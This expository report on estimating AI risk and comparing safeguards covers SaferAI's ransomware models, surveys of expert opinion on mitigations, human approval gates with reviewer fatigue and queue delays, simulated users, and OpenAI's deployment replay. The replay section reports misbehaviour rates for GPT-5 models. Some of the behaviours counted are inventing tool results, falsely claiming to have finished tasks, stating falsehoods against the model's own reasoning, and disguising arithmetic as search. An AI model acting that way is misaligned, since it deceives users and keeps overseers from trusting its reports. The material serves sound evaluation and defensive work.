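### Entering a safeguard

SaferAI assumes that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI system, because they either have got past its safeguards or run a modified copy of a model that anyone can download. To include a safeguard on the AI system, the researchers suggest multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. This extra estimate needs a range like any other. A developer might base it on how long testers take to get past the safeguard, as in Clymer and colleagues' uplift model.

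The new factor should multiply only the damage that AI adds. Suppose a scenario causes $100 million of damage a year without AI and $300 million if every gang has unrestricted access, and a safeguard keeps half the gangs out. Multiplying $300 million by one half gives $150 million, which would be right only if the gangs without access gave up crime. They would more likely carry on as before, so the correct figure is 0.5 × $300 million + 0.5 × $100 million = $200 million.

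The same model can include safeguards that don't involve the AI system. If the named event is "a gang encrypts a company's data", restricting the AI system is an upstream control, and so are stronger login checks, which make it harder to gain administrator rights. Faster recovery is a downstream mitigation. In the table below, the effects of the three safeguards are invented, but the 70% chance of gaining administrator rights and the split of damage between recovery and ransom are SaferAI's figures.

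| Safeguard | Damage left if AI multiplies it by 1.5 | By 3 | By 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI restrictions that keep out half the gangs | 83% | 67% | 55% |
| Login checks that cut the chance of gaining administrator rights from 70% to 49% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery at half the cost | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The ranking of the three options depends on how much AI increases the damage. The AI restrictions do better than the login checks only if AI multiplies damage by more than 2.5, and better than faster recovery only if it multiplies damage by more than 5. SaferAI's human and simulated experts disagreed most about this multiplier, so the choice of experts could decide which safeguard comes out best. Uncertainty about the number of gangs and attempts doesn't change the ranking, because it affects all three options equally.

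Murray and colleagues list deciding where to spend on defence as the first use for models like these, because the models reveal bottlenecks, the steps where attacks are most likely to fail. But when the steps' probabilities are multiplied together, halving the chance of success at any step halves the attack's overall chance of success. A defender therefore needs to know how much each safeguard would lower the chance of success at its step and what it would cost, and can't learn either from the location of the bottlenecks.

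SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers for decisions at present. The researchers think the results can still help with relative questions, such as which risks deserve attention first. That is reasonable for large differences between scenarios but harder to accept for small ones, since the width of a simulated expert's range can turn an increase into a decrease.

### Asking about the safeguards themselves

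Researchers can also skip the steps and ask experts how a safeguard would change the final risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of biological risk, described earlier, did this for two measures: protecting models against jailbreaks and screening synthetic DNA orders. By the experts' median estimates, the two together would remove about nine-tenths of the epidemic risk that AI added.

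SaferAI's models contain no comparable estimate of what safeguards on AI achieve. Someone who could put only one of the two biological measures in place would also need estimates of the risk with each measure alone.

Murray and colleagues discuss whether to ask experts about each step of an attack or for one overall estimate. Small steps are easier to estimate, and they show why a total is high and where further research would help. But a list of steps leaves out routes that an expert might allow for in an overall judgment. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they estimate the same step, so their combined answers may describe an attack that could not happen. Asking for both kinds of estimate would at least show whether the answers agree.

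An earlier survey asked about safeguards without estimating risk. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures that AI developers could take. The experts said how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They also chose the ten measures they would combine.

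| Measure | Experts who agreed, lowest to highest across the four risks |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Audits by outsiders before release | 62–87% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% |
| Filtering dangerous requests and answers | 51–84% |

These percentages show what share of experts think a measure works, not how well it works. A measure that everyone expects to reduce risk by 1% would score higher than one that two-thirds of experts expect to halve it. Small differences in the table also mean little, because even if all 76 experts answered a question, the sampling error on a result of 70% would be about 10 percentage points either way.

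The first three measures are also ways of gathering information. An audit reduces risk only if somebody delays or changes the product because of it, and an incident report only if somebody acts on it. Uuk and colleagues largely avoided this problem by asking the experts to assume that each measure would be legally required, well executed and overseen by competent regulators. This assumption makes the measures easier to compare in principle, but it favours those that are hardest to carry out well. Fewer than 8% of the experts worked in industry, where people would have to carry out the measures.

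The survey is still useful for deciding what to model. It covered 27 measures and four kinds of risk, while SaferAI's nine experts needed 50 sets of answers in each round for a single scenario with no safeguards. An operator could use a survey to shorten the list, then ask experts for numbers only on the measures that remain. But several of the popular measures overlap. Outside audits, risk assessments and outside checks of a company's testing could all miss the same dangerous capability, and separate vote counts for each measure don't show this.

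### Checking estimates of rare events

Experts are well calibrated if the things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Checking this requires many outcomes, which makes it hard to check estimates of epidemic risk. If the yearly risk were 1.25%, the biological study's median for highly capable AI without the two measures, the chance of 50 years without an epidemic would be 53%. At 0.3%, its median for the time of the study, the chance would be 86%. Fifty years without an epidemic would favour the lower estimate only slightly, and it would take about 240 to make the higher one implausible by the usual 5% standard, which is too long to help anyone choosing between safeguards.

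Cyberattacks are common enough to allow better checks of the estimates. SaferAI's best guesses for the ransomware scenario imply 128 successful attacks a year without AI, which could in principle be compared with real cases. The researchers made a rougher comparison by scaling up the gangs' implied income to all ransomware groups. They got about $600 million a year, against a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the check is not fully independent because the scaling used the same assumed number of gangs as the model.

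Other checks measured agreement rather than accuracy. SaferAI tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was far from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, so some did this much more than others. But an expert who is far from the average, confident and right would do badly on this test.

Murray and colleagues also tested one of the experts who reviewed their figures for attacks without AI. They changed three of the twelve probabilities, rewrote the reasons to match, and warned him that some values might be false. He questioned all three. When they raised the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 85%, he called it "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. When they lowered the chance of collecting the company's data from 90% to 25%, he replied that this step would not be much of an obstacle. The researchers conclude that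 the review process works as planned, and it does seem able to catch large errors, at least when the reviewer is looking for them. But they published his comments only on the three altered figures, so it is unclear how readily he objected to the unaltered ones. Even where he agreed with an original figure, it could still be wrong.

They acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong, so they want to make predictions that could fail. They plan to publish forecasts before the results of uplift studies, which are experiments that compare how well people carry out an attack with and without AI. They also suggest watching security companies' data. One of their models predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks per gang once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, and they expect those companies would notice the rise. If a model predicted ten times as much damage and nothing changed,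 they would take that as strong evidence against the model.

In such a test, a rise in attacks might have other causes, as the researchers point out, because AI systems improve while attackers and defenders change their methods. It would also test only the estimate of uplift, not the extra estimate that a safeguard requires. To check the extra estimate, a company would have to predict how many attackers a new restriction will keep out, introduce the restriction, and count those who still get through, including any who have moved to a different AI system.

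## Simulated reviewers, users and publics

Many safeguards depend on people who mean no harm. An approval step works only if the reviewer notices the dangerous request, and a warning works only if the user heeds it. An analyst comparing such safeguards in advance has to model these people, either with an equation or with a language model that plays their part. Both methods can make one safeguard look better than another for reasons unrelated to how real people behave.

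### A reviewer who tires

Suppose the company with the sandboxed agent adds an approval step. A guard program scores the risk of each action the agent proposes, lets low-scoring actions run and sends the rest to a person for approval. If the named event is "a dangerous action runs", approval is an upstream control and undoing the action is a downstream mitigation. The company has to decide the score at which an action needs approval.

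With a reviewer who never makes mistakes, the safest choice is to send every action. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who gets worse as requests pile up. After ℓ requests, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before they start to tire. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches everything in the first 25 requests. At the 50th request the load is 25 above capacity, so reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5. From the 65th request onwards it stays at 0.2.

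Turan applied this formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them hard to judge, and varied the guard's threshold.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

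At a capacity of 25, the company does better by sending the reviewer 64% of the actions than by sending them all. The guard then lets some dangerous actions run without review, but the reviewer is less tired when the others arrive.

This result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges. If reviewers' reliability didn't fall with load, sending everything for review would be safest. Nobody fitted the curve to real reviewers. Without a simulation, the curve's formula gives an average miss rate of 52% if dangerous actions are spread evenly through 125 requests. The simulated rate of 57% is probably higher because of the order of the actions in the data.

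The count of dangerous actions also depends on the labeller's judgment. Turan labelled 83 of the 125 as needing approval or a block. When a language model labelled the same actions in the role of three different reviewers, it called 87 safe as the "pragmatic" reviewer and 45 safe as the "cautious" one.

The formula doesn't account for rest, and the simulation has only one reviewer. If two people, each with a capacity of 25, split the 125 requests, the same hand calculation gives a miss rate of 23% when every request is sent for review, well below the 42% for one reviewer at the best threshold. A company that used the simulation only to tune its guard could therefore miss the better option of hiring a second reviewer.

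### What real reviewers do

Turan's reviewer starts out perfect, unlike real reviewers. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Many of the unsafe requests looked harmless on their own. In one example, an agent asks to send an approved auditor a file that it built from data the user had said must not be sent.

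Volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests, compared with 24.2% for those who used the best interface. That interface showed the user's original restriction and explained what the action would do when combined with earlier steps. Sessions lasted only about 20 minutes, so the volunteers were hardly tired.

These figures can be combined with Turan's by multiplying the simulated reviewer's reliability at each load by the share of unsafe requests the volunteers caught. The result is only a rough guide because the two sets of actions differ.

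| Simulated reviewer | Dangerous actions that get through at the best threshold | If the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect when fresh, capacity 25 | 42% | 57% |
| Ordinary prompt, capacity 25 | 74% | 81% |
| Best interface, capacity 25 | 56% | 67% |
| Best interface, capacity 10 | 67% | 77% |

The best threshold is the same in the first three rows because the multiplication lowers reliability by the same proportion at every load. The assumption of a perfect start therefore has little effect on the company's choice of threshold. It matters much more when the company compares human approval with another safeguard, such as tighter isolation, because approval lets through far more than the simulation predicts.

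The table also suggests that a better prompt could help more than a better threshold. With a capacity of 25, the best interface lets through 67% when the guard sends everything, while the ordinary prompt lets through 74% even at its best threshold. But volunteers took about twice as long per decision with the best interface (a median of 33 seconds against 16), so they might tire after fewer requests. The last row allows for this, and there the interface keeps its lead only if the company also sets the threshold well. A plain log with the same facts did nearly as well as the best interface, at 32.5%, and the difference could be due to chance.

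Evidence about how reviewers change over time is harder to interpret. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The reviewers approved 30.1% of submissions in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. Their comments per review fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval rates for code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient overall.

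This looks like declining attention, but Yu and colleagues can't rule out that the agents' code improved. The data are also not enough to derive a fatigue curve, because they don't show how many of the approved changes were bad. The shift built up over as much as seven months, with a median of 17 reviews per person, rather than over one long sitting. Fatigue that builds up so slowly would need a different remedy. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, whereas a break would be enough for someone who is merely tired.

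Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. Turan's formula doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five. For software that lets users turn on automatic approval, the formula would overrate guards that ask often.

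### A reviewer who is too late

A careful reviewer can still fail by being slow. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposed design for controlling AI agents while they run, treats review as a queue. The average wait before a reviewer starts on a request is

W = P / (cμ − λ)

where λ is the number of requests per hour, c is the number of reviewers, μ is how many requests each can handle per hour, and P is the chance that a request has to wait at all. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and that review times vary in a particular way (exponentially). Suppose each reviewer can handle 12 requests an hour.

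| Requests per hour | Average wait with one reviewer | With two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 minutes | 20 seconds |
| 9 | 15 minutes | 49 seconds |
| 11 | 55 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 12 | Grows without limit | 100 seconds |

Besanson compares the wait with the action's reversibility window, the time in which somebody can undo it without the cost growing. If the company can recall a payment for ten minutes and the reviewer reaches it after fifteen, the review is useless, however good the reviewer's judgment. In this example, with one reviewer, a guard that sends six requests an hour passes the test, but a stricter guard that sends nine fails. A simulation without a queue would rank the stricter guard as safer.

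The average is also a lenient standard, because at six requests an hour the average wait is half the window, yet 18% of requests wait more than ten minutes. Besanson argues that the system must refuse any action that nobody can review in time. In one example, the system holds purchase orders of €50,000 or more for up to ten minutes, then denies any that nobody has reviewed. This prevents the harm but also blocks legitimate work, which a comparison that counts only harmful events would leave out.

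The best threshold may also change from hour to hour. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) proves for a similar queue that the system should send fewer cases to people as the backlog grows, and more when the AI becomes less reliable. It also shows that for some combinations of workload and unreliability, every threshold leads to either unsafe decisions or an endless queue.

Each of these models includes only one of the ways reviewers fail. In Wang and Rachev's model, escalating a case incurs a fee and a delay, but the expert always gets it right. Turan's model includes reviewer mistakes but no delays. A large number of requests probably makes real reviewers both slower and more careless, so either model alone will make human approval look better than it is, especially at high volumes.

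### Simulated customers

To simulate users, analysts increasingly use a language model instead of an equation. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer service agents, one model plays the customer of a shop or an airline, the agent under test tries to help, and a program checks whether the agent left the company's records in the right state. Two studies in 2026 replaced the simulated customer with people and kept the agent and tasks the same.

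For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 for most groups. They chose 18 of the shop tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. A task's level depended on how many times an agent succeeded in five trial runs with a simulated customer, from none (the hardest) to all five, so the simulated success rate averages 50% by design.

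With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, which seems close to the simulated rate because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks that always failed in simulation, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks that succeeded in three of five simulated runs. The gap, regardless of direction, averaged 15 points across the six levels. Some of the error at the hardest level may come from the sorting, since a task that failed five times could succeed on a sixth run with the same simulated customer.

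The choice of simulator also affects the results. On all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A company that tested one safeguard last year and another this year with a newer simulator could mistake the effect of the simulator for an improvement in the safeguard.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on all 165 shop and airline tasks, using a newer agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one of them. A company that relied on that simulator would expect 22 failures per hundred customers when the true figure was 36.

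Simulated customers make the agent's job easier. They tend to supply every detail at once, while a person might write only that they need help with a return. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulated customers are also more polite and push back less when something goes wrong. With four models trained specifically to imitate people, the agent succeeded less often than it did with human customers, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the role rather than to greater realism.

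Neither problem has a simple fix. When one simulator's prompt described how real customers behave, some of its behavior became more like theirs, but its overall likeness score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. More capable models aren't reliably better at simulating people either.

### When the simulated customer picks the wrong safeguard

An error of the same size for every option would not change their ranking. Neither study tested this directly, because each had people interact with only one agent. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) proposes checking whether simulated conversations rank several agents correctly.

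Existing evidence gives some reason to expect simulated users to produce wrong rankings of safeguards. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and judged who had caused each failure. They attributed 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers to the agent alone and 40.0% to the customer. With people, the figures were 24.5% and 62.2%, and the customer's failures usually came from a misunderstanding or an instruction only partly followed.

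Suppose the named event is "the agent makes the wrong change to an order", and the company can afford only one of two upstream controls. Better training would halve the failures caused by the agent, while a confirmation step that shows customers what the agent is about to do would halve those caused by the customer. These effects are invented, but the share of failures from each cause is what Seshadri and colleagues found.

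| Safeguard | Failures prevented, with simulated customers | Failures prevented, with people |
|---|---|---|
| Better training for the agent | 24% | 12% |
| Confirmation step for the customer | 20% | 31% |

Based on the simulation, the company would choose the training, which prevents less than half as many real failures as the confirmation step. The sample is small, but the difference in causes is so large that chance probably doesn't explain all of it.

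A confirmation step also annoys people, and simulated customers seem likely to understate that annoyance. Zhou and colleagues had participants rate their conversations with an agent, then had GPT-5.1 rate the same conversations. The model rated the agent much higher than the participants did on seeming human and being worth using again. A company that relied on such ratings would have little warning that its customers were losing patience.

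Refusals and warnings raise a similar problem. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cuts off real conversations partway and compares the person's next message with a simulator's. Real users pushed back more when the assistant had challenged something they believed. The main simulator, a GPT model, changed its behaviour far less and tended to repeat its request, although another GPT model and two Claude models came closer to people. A trial with the main simulator would therefore underestimate how many arguments a safeguard that contradicts users would cause.

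Simulated customers also resemble some people more than others. In the American sample, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people over 55, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. The simulated success rates were off by an average of 20 points for AAVE speakers, compared with 12 for Standard American English speakers. A safeguard that mainly helps the people the agent serves worst, such as an easy way to reach a human, will therefore look less valuable in simulation than it is.

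### Privacy choices that ran backwards

Privacy decisions, unlike customer service tasks, often have no right answer, and people make them quickly while thinking about something else. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built 30 tests from 15 published studies of people and ran them on 12 language models in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*. The models' average scores ranged from 50 to 64 out of 100.

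Those averages are worse than they sound, because a score of 50 on each of the 11 tests of behaviour means that the simulated people behaved the same way in both conditions being compared. The median score was 51.5. By the benchmark's formula, this corresponds to the behaviour being about 15% more common in one condition than in the other, so half of the simulated effects were smaller than that or went the wrong way.

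One of the original studies found that people reveal more about themselves on a casual-looking quiz page than on a professional-looking survey. Gemini 2.5 Flash reproduced this when each simulated person had only an age, sex, education and income. It scored 76, which under the formula implies that the simulated people disclosed about 11 times as often on the quiz as on the survey. With longer descriptions written for the situation, the same model scored 1, which implies that they disclosed nearly 50 times as often on the survey, because they trusted it and distrusted the quiz. A company choosing a page design to discourage oversharing would reach opposite conclusions depending on which descriptions of the same population it used.

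A high score doesn't show that the simulation got the size of an effect right. The formula for behaviour gives a higher score to a larger simulated difference in the correct direction, whatever the size of the difference among people. A simulation that greatly exaggerates a safeguard's benefit would therefore score higher than an accurate one.

Another test simulated responses to a real safeguard, a visible link to a privacy policy, which had made people in the original study more willing to give true information. When the simulated people were described by their general attitudes to privacy, at least 99 out of 100 gave false information with or without the link. When the descriptions were written for the situation, all 100 did so without the link but only 21 did with it. A company could therefore drop the link as useless or judge it highly effective, depending on how the simulated people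 were described.

No single way of describing people worked best throughout. Situation-specific descriptions gave the best average results on behaviour but the worst on attitudes, where they made the simulated people answer alike. An analyst can find out which description works by comparing the results from each with a human study, but doesn't need the simulation if that study already covers the safeguard in question.

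### A simulated public

Some safeguards, such as rules for what a social media feed shows, act on a whole population. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, simulated 13,835 users of Twitter/X to compare ways of getting people to engage with verified news. A platform trying to limit the harm from AI-written falsehoods would have similar options, though the ones compared in this study aren't safeguards for an AI system.

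GPT-4o-mini simulated every user. In each of 20 steps, a user received a feed of 40 real posts and chose which to like, comment on or repost, and which authors to follow. The researchers assigned users at random to an ordinary feed or one of four altered ones.

| Change to the feed | Engagements with news per step | News as a share of all engagement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 0.23 | 7.6% |
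| Two added, shown as if a celebrity had posted them | 0.35 | 15.0% |
| Four added | 0.36 | 12.0% |
| Two added and moved to the top of the feed | 1.62 | 40.8% |

Moving news to the top ranked first by a wide margin. The order of the next two depends on the measure, because four ordinary posts drew slightly more engagement than two celebrity posts but a smaller share of the total.

The researchers checked their simulation against a field experiment, but the check didn't cover this ranking. The experiment, published by a different Yu and colleagues in 2024, added news to people's YouTube recommendations. The share of news rose by 12.0 percentage points in what people saw and by 16.3 points in what they watched, or 1.36 points of viewing for each point of exposure. In the simulation, this ratio was 1.33 when the feed gained two news posts and 1.11 when it gained four.

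That is good agreement for such different platforms and behaviours, but the closest match comes from the two-post version, which raised exposure by only 4.9 points. The YouTube experiment raised it by 12.0 points, closer to the four-post version's 9.9. The second pair of posts added only 0.90 points of engagement per point of exposure, so a simulated dose as large as the real one would probably give a ratio further below 1.36.

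The experiment tested only the addition of news, and it supports the unsurprising claim that adding news is better than doing nothing. Li, Wertz and colleagues know of no comparable human study of moving news to the top or attributing it to celebrities, so nobody has checked the ranking of the three methods against real people.

The winning method's lead is also suspect, because it mostly reflects the model's strong tendency to engage with whatever comes first. In the unaltered feed, 70% of all engagement went to the first three posts, whether or not they were news. The winning method puts news in the first and third places. If the top three posts shared their engagement equally, two of them would receive 47% of the total, which is not far from the 41% in the simulation.

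People also favour the top of a feed, but they do so because they scroll down and stop at some point. A language model receives all 40 posts at once as one long text, and such models are known to treat the parts of a long text unequally. Li, Wertz and colleagues therefore advise caution about the size of the effect. They suggest separating a post's place in the feed from its place in the text, and then testing people.

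### Why simulated publics are hard to validate

*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 simulations in which language models play interacting people. Many of the researchers relied on judgments of whether the simulated behaviour was believable, which they sometimes made themselves or left to another language model. Believable conversation is weak evidence that a simulation is accurate, because language models are trained to produce it.

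Comparing the simulation with real social patterns is a better test, but different mechanisms can produce the same pattern. Suppose two models of a platform both reproduce the way false stories spread. In one, people share the stories because they believe them, and in the other because their friends have shared them. Fact-checking labels would work well in the first model and badly in the second, but an analyst can't tell from the match with past data which model is right. Language models make this structural uncertainty worse, because nobody can inspect the model and determine why a simulated person shared a story.

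Past data can also be a misleading test, because a language model may have been trained on accounts of the events it is asked to reproduce and can then repeat the outcome without simulating anything. It can't do this for a safeguard that nobody has tried, so matching past data may not show that it can predict that safeguard's effects.

Language models also tend to exaggerate the traits of the groups they imitate. Larooij and Törnberg describe a test of OASIS, the software on which Li, Wertz and colleagues built their simulation. When a comment already had likes or dislikes, the simulated users followed the crowd more strongly than people do. This kind of error would favour safeguards that work through social pressure, such as showing how many readers have flagged a post, over those that rely on people thinking for themselves.

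### Which comparisons to distrust

The errors have different directions, so an analyst can't correct for them by discounting every result by the same amount.

| What the simulation gets wrong | Option that looks too good | Option that looks too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers don't err, tire or fall behind | Human approval, and guards that ask often | Isolation, automatic blocks, and guards that ask rarely |
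| Customers are clear and cooperative | Improving the agent | Helping customers to avoid or correct mistakes |
| Customers are patient and generous | Refusals, warnings and extra questions | Safeguards that users don't notice |
| Everyone communicates like the simulator | Measures for the typical user | Measures for the users an agent serves worst |
| Readers attend mostly to the top of the text | Changing where a post appears | Changing what it says or who posted it |
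| Crowds sway people too easily | Social pressure | Information that people weigh for themselves |

The evidence is strongest for the first two rows. The other rows are reasonable inferences from how simulated people differ from real ones, and nobody has yet tested the safeguards on both groups. For privacy decisions, even the direction of the error depends on how the analyst describes the simulated people.

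A company can check the reviewers' row against its own staff. It can mix harmless test requests that look dangerous with the real ones, count how many each reviewer catches early and late in the day, and replace the assumed fatigue curve with the measured one.

For users, Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing the options broadly in simulation, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to check whether the ranking holds. That smaller set still has to be fairly large. If 36% of conversations fail under one safeguard and 30% under another, the company needs about 500 conversations under each for the gap to be twice its standard error. It could afford to pay people to act out that many airline bookings, and mistakes in them would harm nobody. Rarer failures would require many thousands of conversations, more than it could reasonably pay people to act out, though it may already have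 that many from its real users.

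## Replaying real conversations with a new model

Deployment replay uses messages from real people instead of simulated users. A developer takes a past conversation, cuts it off after one of the user's messages, has a new model write the next reply, and checks that reply for misbehaviour. Doing this hundreds of thousands of times gives an estimate of how often the model will misbehave after release.

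OpenAI calls the method deployment simulation and has tried it on its GPT-5 series. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) compares the forecasts with the models' actual behavior in ChatGPT, a direct check that few simulations of AI risk have had.

The method has five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
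2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list and fixes a grader for each, which is a language model with written instructions for spotting that behaviour. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast.
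5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. All came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business customers, coding agents and any conversation with an attached file, so the results may not hold for those uses.

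They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern what the model says to users, such as harassment, help with violent crime or encouragement of emotional dependence. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results, falsely claiming to have finished a task, or stating something as fact when the model's reasoning indicates it is false.

A GPT-5 model did all the grading, before and after release. If it can't detect some kind of misbehaviour, it will miss that kind both times, and the forecast will look accurate. The check therefore shows whether replay predicts the grader's results, even if those results are wrong.

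### What replay got right and wrong

Replay was good at forecasting the direction of large changes, where a misbehaviour's real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. Over all 20 categories, its forecasts were correct 84% of the time. In the nine categories for which OpenAI has "challenging prompts", a set of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, forecasts from replay were correct 92% of the time, compared with 54% for forecasts from the challenging prompts.

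These percentages come from only 13 cases. Replay got 12 right (92%), and the challenging prompts got 7 right (54%). Three of the cases concern extremism, where the challenging prompts produced no bad replies from any of the models and so couldn't forecast a change. Replay got all three right, but each success probably rests on a difference of one bad reply in about 200,000, by a hand calculation from the published rates. Without extremism, replay got 9 out of 10 right and the challenging prompts got 7 out of 10.

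Before release, a developer knows only which changes replay forecasts, not which rates will actually change by a factor of 1.5. In the same nine categories, replay forecast a change that large 12 times. The direction was right in 10 of those cases, and in 7 the real change was also that large.

The forecast rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the real ones on a logarithmic scale, but much of this reflects stable differences between categories. GPT-5.4 stated fabricated facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content, and any forecast that starts from past rates will get such differences roughly right. By a hand calculation, replay's forecasts for GPT-5.4 have a correlation of 0.88 with the real rates, compared with 0.87 when the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2, are used as the forecast.

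OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. For GPT-5.4, a forecast of no change also had a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

Williams and colleagues had committed in advance to a formal test of whether replay could beat a forecast of no change. Replay did better in 11 of the 20 categories but showed no overall gain. The following examples, with rates per 100,000 replies, show why.

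| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast by replay | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay's best result was on tool results, where it correctly predicted that the rate would triple. Its failure on fabricated facts lowered its score about as much as that success raised it. Replay underestimated the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21. In this behavior, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. A developer who compared the forecast with GPT-5.2's rate would have expected a steep fall when the rate was about to triple. Sampling error can't explain the underestimate, because the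 real rate would have produced about 70 cases in a replay of 200,000 conversations, and the forecast implies about three.

Replay beat the forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This is somewhat reassuring for a developer worried about surprises, although a forecast of no change is bound to do badly where rates changed a lot.

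The researchers registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The second set was therefore still a blind test, though not strictly a forecast. The first set, the only one a developer could have used in deciding whether to release the model, was slightly worse overall than assuming no change.

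Williams and colleagues later found two errors in the figures they had registered for comparison, and correcting them made replay look worse. One error was a rate for fabricated facts entered as 74 instead of 267.7. They report the corrected results and say replay's remaining advantage over the challenging prompts no longer counts as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

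Some of replay's errors affect both models, so they matter less when the developer only wants to know which model is worse. Replay gave harassment rates of 34.2 for GPT-5.1 and 29.2 for GPT-5.2, while the real rates were 70.4 and 56.0. The simulated rates were about half the real ones, but they ranked the models correctly and came close to the real proportional fall. Driving researchers look for this kind of accuracy, called relative validity, in simulators. Replay doesn't always achieve it. For the same two models, it forecast a fall in sexual content, but the real rate rose by two-thirds.

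### Separating the sources of error

A forecast for GPT-5.4 can be wrong because people talked to GPT-5.4 about different things than they had to GPT-5.2, or because the replay differed from the real product, for instance in how its tools worked. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by running an extra replay after release, in which GPT-5.4 responded again to conversations people had already had with it.

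That gives three rates for each misbehaviour: the real one, the one from replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations, and the original forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations. The real rate and the replay of the same model's conversations differ only in the environment. The two replays share a model and an environment, so they differ only in the conversations. The full error is the product of the two:

real ÷ forecast = (real ÷ own conversations) × (own conversations ÷ forecast)

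The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The full error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The environment error and the remaining error can also partly cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the replay was realistic.

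This is fairly good news, because a developer can improve its own test environment more easily than it can predict what people will ask. Williams and colleagues suspect that the large errors came mainly from a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed that difference, but they haven't yet shown that the fix removes the large errors from a new forecast.

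The choice of past conversations still matters. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the product. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period and now think that using the most recent ones might have been better.

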